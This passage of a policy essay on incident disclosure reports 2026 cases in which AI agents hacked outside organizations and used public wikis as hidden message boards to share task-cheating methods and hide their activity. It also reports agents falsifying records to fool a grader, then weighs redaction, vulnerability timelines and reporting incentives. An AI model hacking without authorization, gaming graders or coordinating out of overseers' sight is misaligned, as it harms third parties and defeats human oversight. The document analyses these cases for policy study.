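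In August, while gathering material for outside investigators, Anthropic found transcripts that its search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. When Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on September 9, it also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. Further experiments suggested that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and had been reckless. "We should have avoided making such strong claims", the company wrote, adding that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

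It was reasonable for Anthropic to publish the first notice before finishing the investigation, since the affected organizations needed a warning in July and could wait until September for a theory of the models' reasoning. But the first notice gave an explanation more favorable to Anthropic's models, and readers got the correction only because Anthropic chose to keep investigating and publish the result.

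On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed the break-in by one of its models. Google made a similar disclosure about Gemini the following month, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

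### The German wiki

On September 4, Reuters reported an incident that OpenAI had not announced. According to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board in May. They made more than 15,000 edits, swapping ways to cheat on their tasks and hide what they were doing. In June the site's moderator started deleting the pages, and the agents made backups.

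Researchers from Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found the messages in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorized agents. About half of the accounts had names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Others said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

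OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the episode was similar to others it had already disclosed and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behavior. It promised to publish its own framework within weeks.

OpenAI could have mentioned the wiki earlier, when two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when it received the report. European officials may therefore have known about the wiki before the American public did.

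By September 9, six sets of investigators had traced the agents to more than ten other sites (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). One investigator counted 18 and Nightingale counted 23, though Reuters could not verify every claim. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008.

Satter and Seetharaman acknowledge that this behavior was closer to spam than to hacking. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents can't make a public announcement every time one of them misbehaves. Telling the sites' owners would have been much easier, but Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five of the other wikis, said that OpenAI had not contacted him. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

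The table measures each delay from the start of the incident.

| Incident | Start | Who found it | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, September 9 | About eight months |
| Break-ins by three other Claude models | April for the earliest | Anthropic, July 24 | Anthropic, July 30 | Up to four months |
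| OpenAI agents' message boards in training | May 12 | An OpenAI team, in late May | OpenAI, August 5 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI agents' use of the German wiki | May | OpenAI, on an unknown date; Nightingale, in late August | Nightingale and Reuters, September 4 | Three to four months |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, within days | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI's role, July 21 | Five days; ten days for OpenAI's role |

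The public heard soonest about the attack on Hugging Face, which detected it without outside help. The company has a security team and an automated system that looks for intruders. DseWiki has a volunteer, who could see the strange edits but not where they came from. The organizations that Claude models broke into did not know until Anthropic told them, and might never have found out otherwise.

### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

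OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. Their 91-page report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behavior.

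The investigators agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents penetrated, and whether the company investigated and responded properly. They also could not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free model use that they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and they could state publicly whether it had removed anything important. They reported no significant cuts other than those marked in the text, which included details of how OpenAI had trained the main model.

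Within those limits, they received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' recorded reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. To check whether OpenAI had given them a selective sample, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13.

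Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. They found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were looking for information about the automated grader on Hugging Face, because they thought it might detect that they had cheated. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the grader. The grader never ran the check they were worried about, so they could have passed by just submitting their answers.

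The correction matters because the two motives suggest different remedies. If the agents' only aim is to steal answers, a company can store the answers more securely. Agents that falsify records to deceive a grader might also falsify the records that people use to supervise them, although the investigators found no agent whose stated aim was to deceive people.

The volume of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also could not question the main model.

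Critics objected mostly to the terms of the investigation. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that it was like investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups such as METR depend on the companies for future access, and so have reason to avoid upsetting them. The investigators praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and called the investigation an excellent precedent.

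Reuters published the story of the German wiki nine days after the report came out, and it showed the drawback of the agreed scope. The investigators had agreed not to pursue several questions, including whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern. They also could not have said whether OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings, because the late-May observations fell outside the dates they covered.

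Anthropic later offered METR broader terms for its own incidents. The eight-week agreement can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. OpenAI could presumably have agreed to something similar. But Anthropic also chose what to offer, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's consent.

### Reports of misuse

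In all of these cases the models acted against their developers' wishes, but companies also disclose incidents of people misusing their models. OpenAI has published occasional threat reports since February 2024, and Anthropic began its own in 2025. The reports describe people whose accounts the company has closed for activities such as running scams, spreading propaganda or writing malicious software. Each company decides which cases to include.

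The best-known example is Anthropic's account of a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published the account on November 13, according to Fortune (2025). The attackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. They targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful, as CircleID reported.

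Anthropic said it spent the ten days after detection investigating, closing accounts, notifying affected organizations and working with the authorities. If so, the two-month wait for publication did little harm to the victims. The wait was worse for other possible targets, which could not look for the same attackers until they knew about them.

Anthropic declined to identify the targets or the data the attackers might have taken. Several security specialists complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file names, that defenders use to search their own systems for an intruder. Some doubted that the attack had been as automated as Anthropic claimed. *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, discusses this skepticism but still treats the misuse of AI agents as a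 real concern.

The complaint about missing traces is stronger than the one about missing names. A bank's security team needs traces to search for, whether or not it knows which other bank the spies chose. Anthropic may have given traces to defenders privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The spying campaign and the break-ins of 2026 all involved hacking, so they don't show how often people try to use AI models to make biological weapons. A lack of public examples would not show that nobody had tried, because a company that caught someone trying would have good reason to go to the police first and might never publish the case.

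### What outsiders can collect

Outsiders have built their own records of AI incidents. Sean McGregor began work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, because he wanted the industry to learn from its failures as aviation does. Its entries range from faked videos used in fraud to chatbots accused of encouraging suicide, and draw largely on published reports. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies and governments have not contributed incidents of their own as he had hoped. He blames companies' fear of lawsuits and the political difficulty of making governments collect evidence against powerful firms.

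He advises governments to start with security incidents, because they already run systems for sharing software weaknesses and few people object to them. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path toward federal reporting.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to turn news stories into incident entries. Its entries on the German wiki incident show how unreliable the results can be. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the incident to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. Both years are wrong. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the incident with the attack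 on Hugging Face. Someone counting entries could therefore find three incidents when there were two.

An editor could fix those errors, but not the delay. The entries date from September 4 and 6, after newspapers had reported the story, although the agents had been using the wiki since May. A database built from news reports also cannot include an event that only the company knows about. Anthropic's January break-in could not have appeared in one before September, because the company did not find it until August.

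Nightingale's researchers did better by looking for traces of the agents themselves. They matched user names and odd strings of text across public websites, which did not require OpenAI's cooperation. This method works only when agents leave public traces, so nobody outside OpenAI could have used it to find the message boards on the company's internal network.

### Candor on the companies' terms

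The companies deserve some credit for publishing most of these incidents, although no US law clearly required it. Anthropic searched its own files for problems, told organizations about incidents they had not noticed, and released a transcript of its most worrying case so that others could study it. OpenAI gave outsiders the raw reasoning of more than a thousand agents, which companies usually keep private.

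AI companies also decided when to disclose incidents and how much to say. OpenAI claimed responsibility for the Hugging Face attack after the victim had gone public and told the police, when silence would have been risky. It said nothing publicly about the wiki incident, where the victim was a hobby site and nobody was asking questions in public. Disclosure can also make a company look good. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes the announcement that a model had hacked another firm as "both an alarming admission and a subtle brag".

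In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 by making developers monitor models for break-ins during training and testing. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could shut out smaller competitors, but that the protections might be needed anyway.

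California is no longer relying on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack, Mission Local reported, and the state sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

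The suit therefore concerns the subject that METR and Redwood had agreed not to cover. In a civil case the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and it will probably ask who saw the warning signs in late May and what they did about them. The public will learn the answers only if they enter the open court record. Companies often ask judges to seal sensitive documents, and a settlement could end the case before trial.

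## The security argument: does disclosure help attackers?

Companies and agencies that keep incidents quiet often give security as the reason. The NRC gave it for withholding its documents on the Erwin spill, and so did the agencies behind the 1999 law on chemical plants' worst-case scenarios. The argument has five premises:

1. An incident report contains something that attackers lack.
2. Publishing the report gives it to them, while sharing it privately with people who can fix the problem does not.
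3. They can use it to do harm.
4. Withholding it would keep it from them.
5. The likely harm outweighs what defenders and the public would gain.

If any of these is false for a given fact, the argument gives no reason to hide that fact. Four invented reports show how much the answer varies:

- **The needlestick:** a university describes how a technician injecting an infected mouse stuck the needle into her thumb.
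- **The lock:** a laboratory reports that the lock on its plague freezer has failed, and gives the building and room.
- **The AI misuse:** a company explains how a user worded his questions to get a model's help in making a toxin.
- **The software flaw:** a company describes a break-in and names the weakness that the intruders used, in a program that thousands of other organizations run and whose maker has not repaired it.

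### What an attacker would learn

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already known, because an attacker with many possible methods saves time by learning which ones worry experts.

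The room number of the plague freezer is a data hazard while the lock is broken. The wording that got past the AI model's safeguards and the name of the software flaw are data hazards too. The needlestick report contains none, since everyone who has used a syringe knows that needles slip, and the university's own papers probably name the virus. NIH's draft policy would not let institutions redact a pathogen's name for that reason.

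Attention hazards have historical precedents. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took it as a sign that the weapons were useful. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own program. But if this kind of hazard were enough to justify silence, it would justify silence about almost any danger. Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary may infer that the secret is valuable.

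### Private sharing and publication

If the laboratory tells the police and the select agent program about the broken lock, they can guard the freezer until someone repairs the lock. Members of the public who read about it can do nothing to help. Private sharing therefore provides nearly all the safety benefit of publication without the risk of helping an attacker.

The distinction is harder to maintain for software. Thousands of organizations need a warning about a flaw, and someone among them may leak it. The repair also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. Writing for Project Zero, the Google team that looks for such flaws, Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI has made this comparison so fast that attacks may begin almost as soon as a repair comes out.

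Even a bare announcement that a program has an unpatched flaw may be enough for attackers to find it. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who said his AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about.

### Who could use the information, and who would find it anyway

A report is more dangerous if many people could act on it. As Lewis and colleagues point out, even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state, while one person could exploit a weakness in a bank's software. Few people could reach the plague freezer before the repair, get past the building's other barriers, and keep the stolen bacteria alive, but anyone with an account could try the wording that fooled the AI model.

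Publishing the model's answer may be more dangerous than publishing the wording of the prompt, because instructions can make up for some of the training that a would-be poisoner lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare hazardous knowledge to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish, and a single piece matters less if many others are missing. So the company would need to establish whether the model had supplied a difficult step or repeated textbook information.

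Withholding a method also works better against many unskilled attackers than against a few highly skilled ones. The skilled ones will probably discover an easy method themselves, so hiding it mainly hurts defenders. Most unskilled attackers would never find it, so publishing even an easy method is risky when there are many of them. AI is making this distinction less useful for software, since unskilled attackers can now use a model to search for flaws. Secrecy still delays them, but for less time than before. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people are finding the same flaws more often.

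In the AI misuse case, the user already knows the method and can share it. Even if the company publishes nothing, the wording may spread on a forum that other developers do not monitor. The lock's failure would be easier to keep from outsiders, though people who work in the building may already know about it.

### What secrecy costs

In 2013, researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, which they believed existing antitoxins could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium that produces the toxin, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralized it. Lewis and colleagues use the case to show that too much caution can make a danger harder to measure.

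Lewis and colleagues are less confident about publication when the worst case is more severe, and would demand a stronger reason for it. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that adding a gene to mousepox, a mouse virus, let it kill vaccinated mice. Someone might try the same change on smallpox, a related virus that kills about 30 percent of the people it infects. Critics thought the scientists should have kept the result quiet, while defenders thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs.

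Both cases concern research results, which other scientists need in detail. Most incident reports, by contrast, are useful without the dangerous details. A neighbor of a laboratory might want to know that its plague freezer was unlocked for a weekend and that nobody noticed, but doesn't need the room number. The public should know that an AI model helped someone with a toxin, how long the company took to notice, and what the company changed, but a report can say all this without printing the model's answer.

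The security argument therefore gives no reason to hide anything about the needlestick. It justifies hiding the lock's location and the AI model's answer, but not the fact that the model answered. The argument is strongest for the software flaw, but keeping that flaw secret could also harm users the most, because some would be able to switch off the program until it was repaired if they knew about the flaw.

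### When an opponent reads the report

*Biosecurity in an age of open science* distinguishes accidental exposure and release from deliberate misuse. In one accident, discovered in 2015, the United States had sent out live anthrax that was supposed to be inactivated, in 575 shipments to eight countries over a decade. Explaining why the inactivation failed could help other laboratories and would not make the bacteria any harder to kill, but an attacker can change plans after reading a report.

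The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Mail handlers needed a warning at once, and the FBI published photographs of the letters, hoping someone would recognize the writing. But if it had published all its evidence, the sender would have known what to destroy. A report on misuse can also show the offender how investigators detected the crime and which safeguards nearly worked.

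The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. A scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, secrecy about laboratory incidents would not have stopped him, because he already had the bacteria, the skills and access to the laboratory. Congress made laboratories' incident notices secret in 2002, after the attacks, but that secrecy can work only against outsiders.

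Confidentiality makes more sense for suspicious orders of synthetic DNA. DNA suppliers that screen orders compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customers are. Under US guidance from 2023, a company that cannot resolve its doubts about an order should contact the FBI. A public notice would alert an attacker, who could then try a different name or supplier. Some suppliers do not screen orders at all, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. A notice would also cast suspicion on customers who may be honest scientists with unusual projects.

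The details of a suspicious order are useful to other suppliers but not to the public. If one company refuses a customer, the next will not know unless someone warns it. A private channel between the police and suppliers would let them share these warnings, and a published yearly count of reports and their outcomes would show whether anyone was acting on them.

### Redacting the dangerous fields

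Lewis and colleagues advise disclosing information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. For an incident report, this usually means removing a few facts and publishing the rest. The table applies this advice to the four reports.

| Report | Publish promptly | Hold back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The needlestick | The pathogen, how the accident happened, the treatment and the remedy | The technician's name, for privacy | Permanently |
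| The lock | After the repair: how long the lock was broken, whether anything was missing, and why nobody noticed | The building, the room and the type of lock | The type, until other laboratories have checked theirs; the location, permanently |
| The AI misuse | The kind of harm, how long the misuse lasted, and what the company did | The user's wording and the model's answer | The wording, until developers have blocked it; the answer, permanently |
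| The software flaw | That a break-in happened and what the intruders reached | The program's name and the technical details | Until the repair or a fixed deadline |

When a public report is redacted, the people who can fix the problem should still be able to get the full account privately. Other laboratories may have bought the same lock, and other AI developers may need to test their models against the same wording.

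### Delay until repair

Software specialists have a standard procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for details that are dangerous only until a flaw is fixed. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the program's maker and sets a date for making it public. The maker has until then to fix it. Without a date, the maker could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and never pay to fix it.

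| Organization | Usual deadline | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days after the report | 60 days from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports from January 1, 2027: 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | As early as 45 days after first trying to contact the maker | – |

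Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* extends the disclosure deadline by 14 days if the maker is progressing toward a fix. It cuts the deadline to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy at that point mostly keeps users from protecting themselves. Authorities can be told about a flaw before the public. According to a timetable in *Policy Pulse* (2026), manufacturers in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are already using within 24 hours since September 11, 2026.

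Shorter deadlines may expose flaws before anyone has repaired them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected flaws in open-source programs and knew of repairs for only 629 of them, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Some reports were recent and others may have been false alarms, but maintainers were struggling to keep up. Software makers also warned Silvanovich that a strict deadline could lead them to fix a minor flaw before a worse one that had no deadline, or cause some companies to give up. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline in stages.

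A disclosure deadline also works only if whoever sets it is willing to enforce it. In November Anthropic admitted that some serious flaws were still unpublished after its own 90-day limit, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

Specialists disagree about how soon to publish the details of a flaw after it is repaired. Project Zero used to wait 30 more days so that users could install the repair. Silvanovich has dropped that delay, arguing that it creates a false sense of secrecy because attackers can learn the details from the repair itself. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days, down from 45. Silvanovich's argument is persuasive about skilled attackers, but a short wait may still slow less skilled ones.

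In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero publicly names the maker and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without waiting for a repair, but does not describe the flaw. This puts pressure on the maker, but it may also show attackers where to look if they can find a flaw just from knowing that one exists.

Anthropic's public list of software flaws reveals less. Each entry starts as a date and a code calculated from the details of the flaw. Nobody can practically recover the details from the code, but anyone can later check that the published details match it. Anthropic adds the severity after telling the maintainer about the flaw, and names the program only when the deadline expires. A company that has had a break-in could use the same method to commit to a full account without helping anyone repeat the attack.

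### Problems that nobody can fully repair

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the flaw can be repaired. A locksmith can fix a freezer door in a day, but a weakness in the body's defenses or in a vaccine may have no quick fix. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, considers flaws in the software that screens DNA orders. He thinks a countdown to publication may suit an ordinary programming error but not a gap that would let someone obtain dangerous DNA, because that gap may be impossible to close in the usual time. He still wants the finder to tell the toolmakers and policymakers who need to know.

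A team led by Microsoft found such a gap in 2023. In computer simulations, it used AI to redesign ricin, a potent poison, into thousands of versions that might still work, and screening programs missed many of them. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* recounts that the team worked quietly for ten months on a fix and distributed it to DNA companies around the world. The team published the study on October 2, 2025.

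The repair was incomplete. According to eWeek, the updated programs caught 72 percent of the redesigned toxins on average, including nearly all the most dangerous ones. The team planned to put its sensitive data under managed access, which requires people to show a legitimate need before seeing it. If the team had waited for a perfect repair, it might never have published. The AI misuse in the table could also be hard to fix completely, because similar wordings may still work after one is blocked.

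### Someone else to check the redactions

The organization that had the incident should not be the only one to decide what is too dangerous to publish. A reviewer who sees the full report can ask who could use each deleted fact and how. Select agent inspectors could do this for the lock, and a government institute that tests AI models could do it for the misuse. For software, an outside coordinator already steps in when a maker does not respond, and Anthropic aims to call one in after 15 days. Outside review of the needlestick report would only delay it.

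An outside reviewer can be too cautious as well. Officials may face blame if a published detail helps an attacker, but they are seldom blamed for withholding a harmless one. The NRC was independent of the company at Erwin and still hid far too much. Reviewers should therefore have to give a reason for each deletion and a date for reconsidering it.

### A national-security regime for AI incidents

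In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) of the AI safety organization Apollo Research proposes a system built around a government agency. Developers would first have to write a "national security case" for each of their most capable models before releasing it. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, for example by helping people build biological weapons.

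An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. If the developer had claimed that its safeguards prevented help with cyberattacks, and a user got around them, the developer would have to tell the agency within 24 hours of discovering this, even if nobody had been hurt. That makes the trigger much broader than California's. However, the proposal covers only models already released to the public, so it would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in.

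Ortega illustrates this with an attacker who uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer discovers the misuse and calls the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid's operators and gives the police the attacker's details. About three weeks later it begins an investigation. It uses the developer's records and access to the model to work out how the attacker got past the safeguards, then orders all relevant developers to test their models against similar attempts.

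This would work well in the invented example of AI misuse, because the people who could stop an attack would hear within hours and other developers would learn from the failure without anyone publishing a method. But a developer could reduce its duty to report by making fewer claims in its case. To prevent this, Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before the model is released. He leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, and developers and officials would probably argue about that.

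The proposal contains no duty to tell the public, which is striking because Ortega bases much of his design on nuclear power and aviation, where the public can read many incident reports. An agency that worked only in private might learn that a company had ignored the same weakness three times, and the company's customers would not find out.

Secrecy for the sake of security also protects reputations. Bostrom uses the term "embarrassment hazard" for the danger that embarrassing facts will come out, which he notes can cost some firms billions of dollars. He warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. If the agency had approved a security case that later failed, it could share the company's interest in silence.

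A fact can be both embarrassing and dangerous, so the objection does not show that any particular secret is unjustified. But most facts that embarrass a developer, such as how long it took to notice the misuse, are of little use to an attacker. In the electricity grid case, the agency could wait until the danger had passed, then name the company, report that its safeguards had failed, and publish the changes the agency had ordered. It would have to withhold little more than the attacker's method, any weakness not yet fixed, and evidence the police still needed.

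## The stigma argument: does publicity stop people from reporting?

Another argument for keeping incidents quiet is that publicity discourages reporting, which would be a problem even if no attacker ever read a report. Most incidents come to light only if someone chooses to report them. If a rule makes reports public, the argument goes, people will file fewer of them or leave more out, and other laboratories and companies will miss lessons worth more than whatever the public gains.

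Biology laboratories do depend on people to report their own mistakes. GAO points out that much laboratory work is solitary, so the person who made a mistake may be the only one who knows about it. Nuclear safety officers can use a radiation detector to find traces of a breach, for instance on a telephone outside the laboratory. Biologists have no such instrument, and the only objective proof of most accidents is that someone falls ill. AI companies depend less on people coming forward, because their computers can record what a model did.

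### Whose reputation?

Publicity can hurt a person, an institution or a whole field. A technician may fear for her job, her degree or her colleagues' respect. Leaving her name out of the public report protects her from strangers. According to GAO, agricultural researchers at one university feared retaliation from groups opposed to their work. The university posted its incident reports online but removed details that would identify people or laboratories to outsiders. Other scientists could still often work out who was involved, because few people handle a given pathogen in a given way.

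Hiding the technician's name does not address a university's fear of losing grants or local support for a new laboratory. Scientists may also worry about their field. One biosafety professional told ABSA International (2026) that they foresaw "weaponization of biosafety policies to discredit science". The comment was about federal policy in general, but a scientist who thinks this way may worry that a colleague's public report will help people who want to discredit the field.

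Stigma is different from legal liability and the loss of trade secrets. A report can help someone sue a company, or reveal how it trains its models, even if nobody thinks less of the company. Redaction can protect a secret, and limits on how courts and regulators use a report can reduce the legal risk, but neither makes an incident less embarrassing. NIH's draft form lets universities redact trade secrets but has no exemption for embarrassing information.

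The form also exposes only the principal investigator, whose name NIH considers already public because it appears in grant databases. The principal investigator is often the technician's boss and among the first to hear of an accident. An investigator who expects her name to appear on the university's website has a reason to play the accident down. NIH could collect the name but replace it with a permanent laboratory code in the public version. Readers could still spot a laboratory with repeated accidents, although a determined reader might work out whose it was.

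### What laboratories say they fear

From 2013 through 2015, 201 of the 275 organizations registered to hold select agents reported no theft, loss or release. CDC worried that some were not reporting incidents and asked the inspector general of its parent department, HHS, to find out how laboratories experienced reporting. HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) draws on usable answers from 21 of the 22 organizations that investigators chose, which varied in size and type.

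Ten of the 21 organizations named something that did or might discourage reporting. Eight of those ten mentioned fear of negative consequences, including five that feared punishment and four that feared damage to their reputation. Three found the process burdensome. One said the joint form for theft, loss and release made an accident look like a crime. Eleven organizations wanted assurance that reporting would not lead to punishment.

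We can learn little about the effect of publicity from these answers, because the law already keeps select agent reports secret. Four organizations feared for their reputations anyway. They may have been worried about leaks, or they may have cared most about their standing with the regulator. GAO recounts one such leak, in which details about particular laboratories reached the press after CDC gave them to Congress. CDC then began removing such details from what it sends to Congress.

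HHS OIG found no evidence that any of the 21 organizations was under-reporting, but its check was weak. Seven had never reported an event, and the investigators looked at whether CDC's inspectors had cited them for failing to report. An inspector would seldom discover a needlestick that nobody wrote down. The seven were also smaller, with an average of three laboratories against nine for the others, so they may have had fewer accidents. The sample was not random, and because the inspector general can fine laboratories that break the select agent rules, an organization that was under-reporting was unlikely to admit it in the survey.

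### What NIH heard in 2026

NIH collected more opinions while preparing its new biosafety policy. At a February 2026 meeting with NIH, a campus safety manager commented that anonymous reporting "would encourage incident reporting in a non-punitive way" (NIH, 2026). The same sentence appears in NIH's *NESBR Summary* (2026), the notes of another meeting, beside a request for a clear trigger.

Other participants worried more about workload. In NIH's *U. Chicago 2 13 26 Summary* (2026), one commenter asked that reporting depend on the risk of the exposure. One of the campus safety managers wanted each institution's biosafety committee to decide which incidents were important enough to send to NIH. That would save work, but it would also let the institution with the most to lose decide which incidents NIH learns about.

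ABSA International supported transparency and learning from incidents in its own recommendations, and did not make the stigma argument. It objected only to reporting minimal-risk exposures to NIH. The member comments it attached were more varied. One member wanted a national collection of anonymized incident data but called the idea a "pipe dream". Another wanted NIH to consider institutions' safety practices, and how they respond to lapses, when it awards grants. Nine people "liked" that comment, although linking grants to safety lapses could give a university a stronger reason to hide an accident than publishing incidents online would.

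Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stronger oversight of pathogen research, took the opposite side, telling NIH in January that full transparency about incidents was important (NIH, 2026).

NIH received all these comments months before it proposed, in August, that institutions post their reports, so the commenters were not responding to that proposal. The comments show how some professionals expected punishment, anonymity and paperwork to affect reporting, but none of the commenters measured how many reports publicity would deter.

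### The Danish reform

Denmark is the usual example of a country that received far more reports after changing its rules. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report safety events and protected them from punishment if they reported promptly and had not been grossly negligent. Controllers who failed to report could face a penalty. The law also kept the reports confidential, so journalists could no longer obtain them through records requests.

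Reports are usually said to have risen from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the year after. These figures are rough and probably overstate the effect, because the new system also invited reports of much smaller events. Reports of one serious kind of event, in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, are usually said to have risen from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Danish airspace seems unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so at least part of this increase probably came from fuller reporting.

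Denmark's reform is good evidence that the law can make people report more. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from confidentiality, because Denmark introduced confidentiality, protection from punishment and a penalty for not reporting at the same time. A country that protected controllers from punishment but published their reports without names might have seen nearly as large an increase, or a much smaller one.

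Boston University has kept receiving incident reports while publishing them, including reports of minor incidents. Its *Potential Exposure Incident Reporting Summary October to December 2024* (2025) lists a monkey scratch and a thumb cut on a blade. This is limited evidence that publicity doesn't stop people from reporting, because nobody knows how many incidents staff would report if the university published nothing.

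The entries also give little detail. For a needlestick involving a drug-resistant bacterium, the university lists the cause as "human error" and the remedy as less "extra hand movement" and a training course. Another laboratory could learn almost nothing from this. Publicity may have discouraged a franker account, or staff may have shortened a longer internal file. Someone with access to both versions could tell which happened. The same comparison would be worth making under NIH's draft, because it requires universities to describe the root cause and any departure from procedure on the form they must post.

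### When hiding an incident pays

A common reply to the stigma argument is that concealing an incident harms an institution more in the end than reporting it, as it did Texas A&M, which reported a *Brucella* infection late. But the threat of greater harm deters an institution from concealing an incident only if it expects someone to find out.

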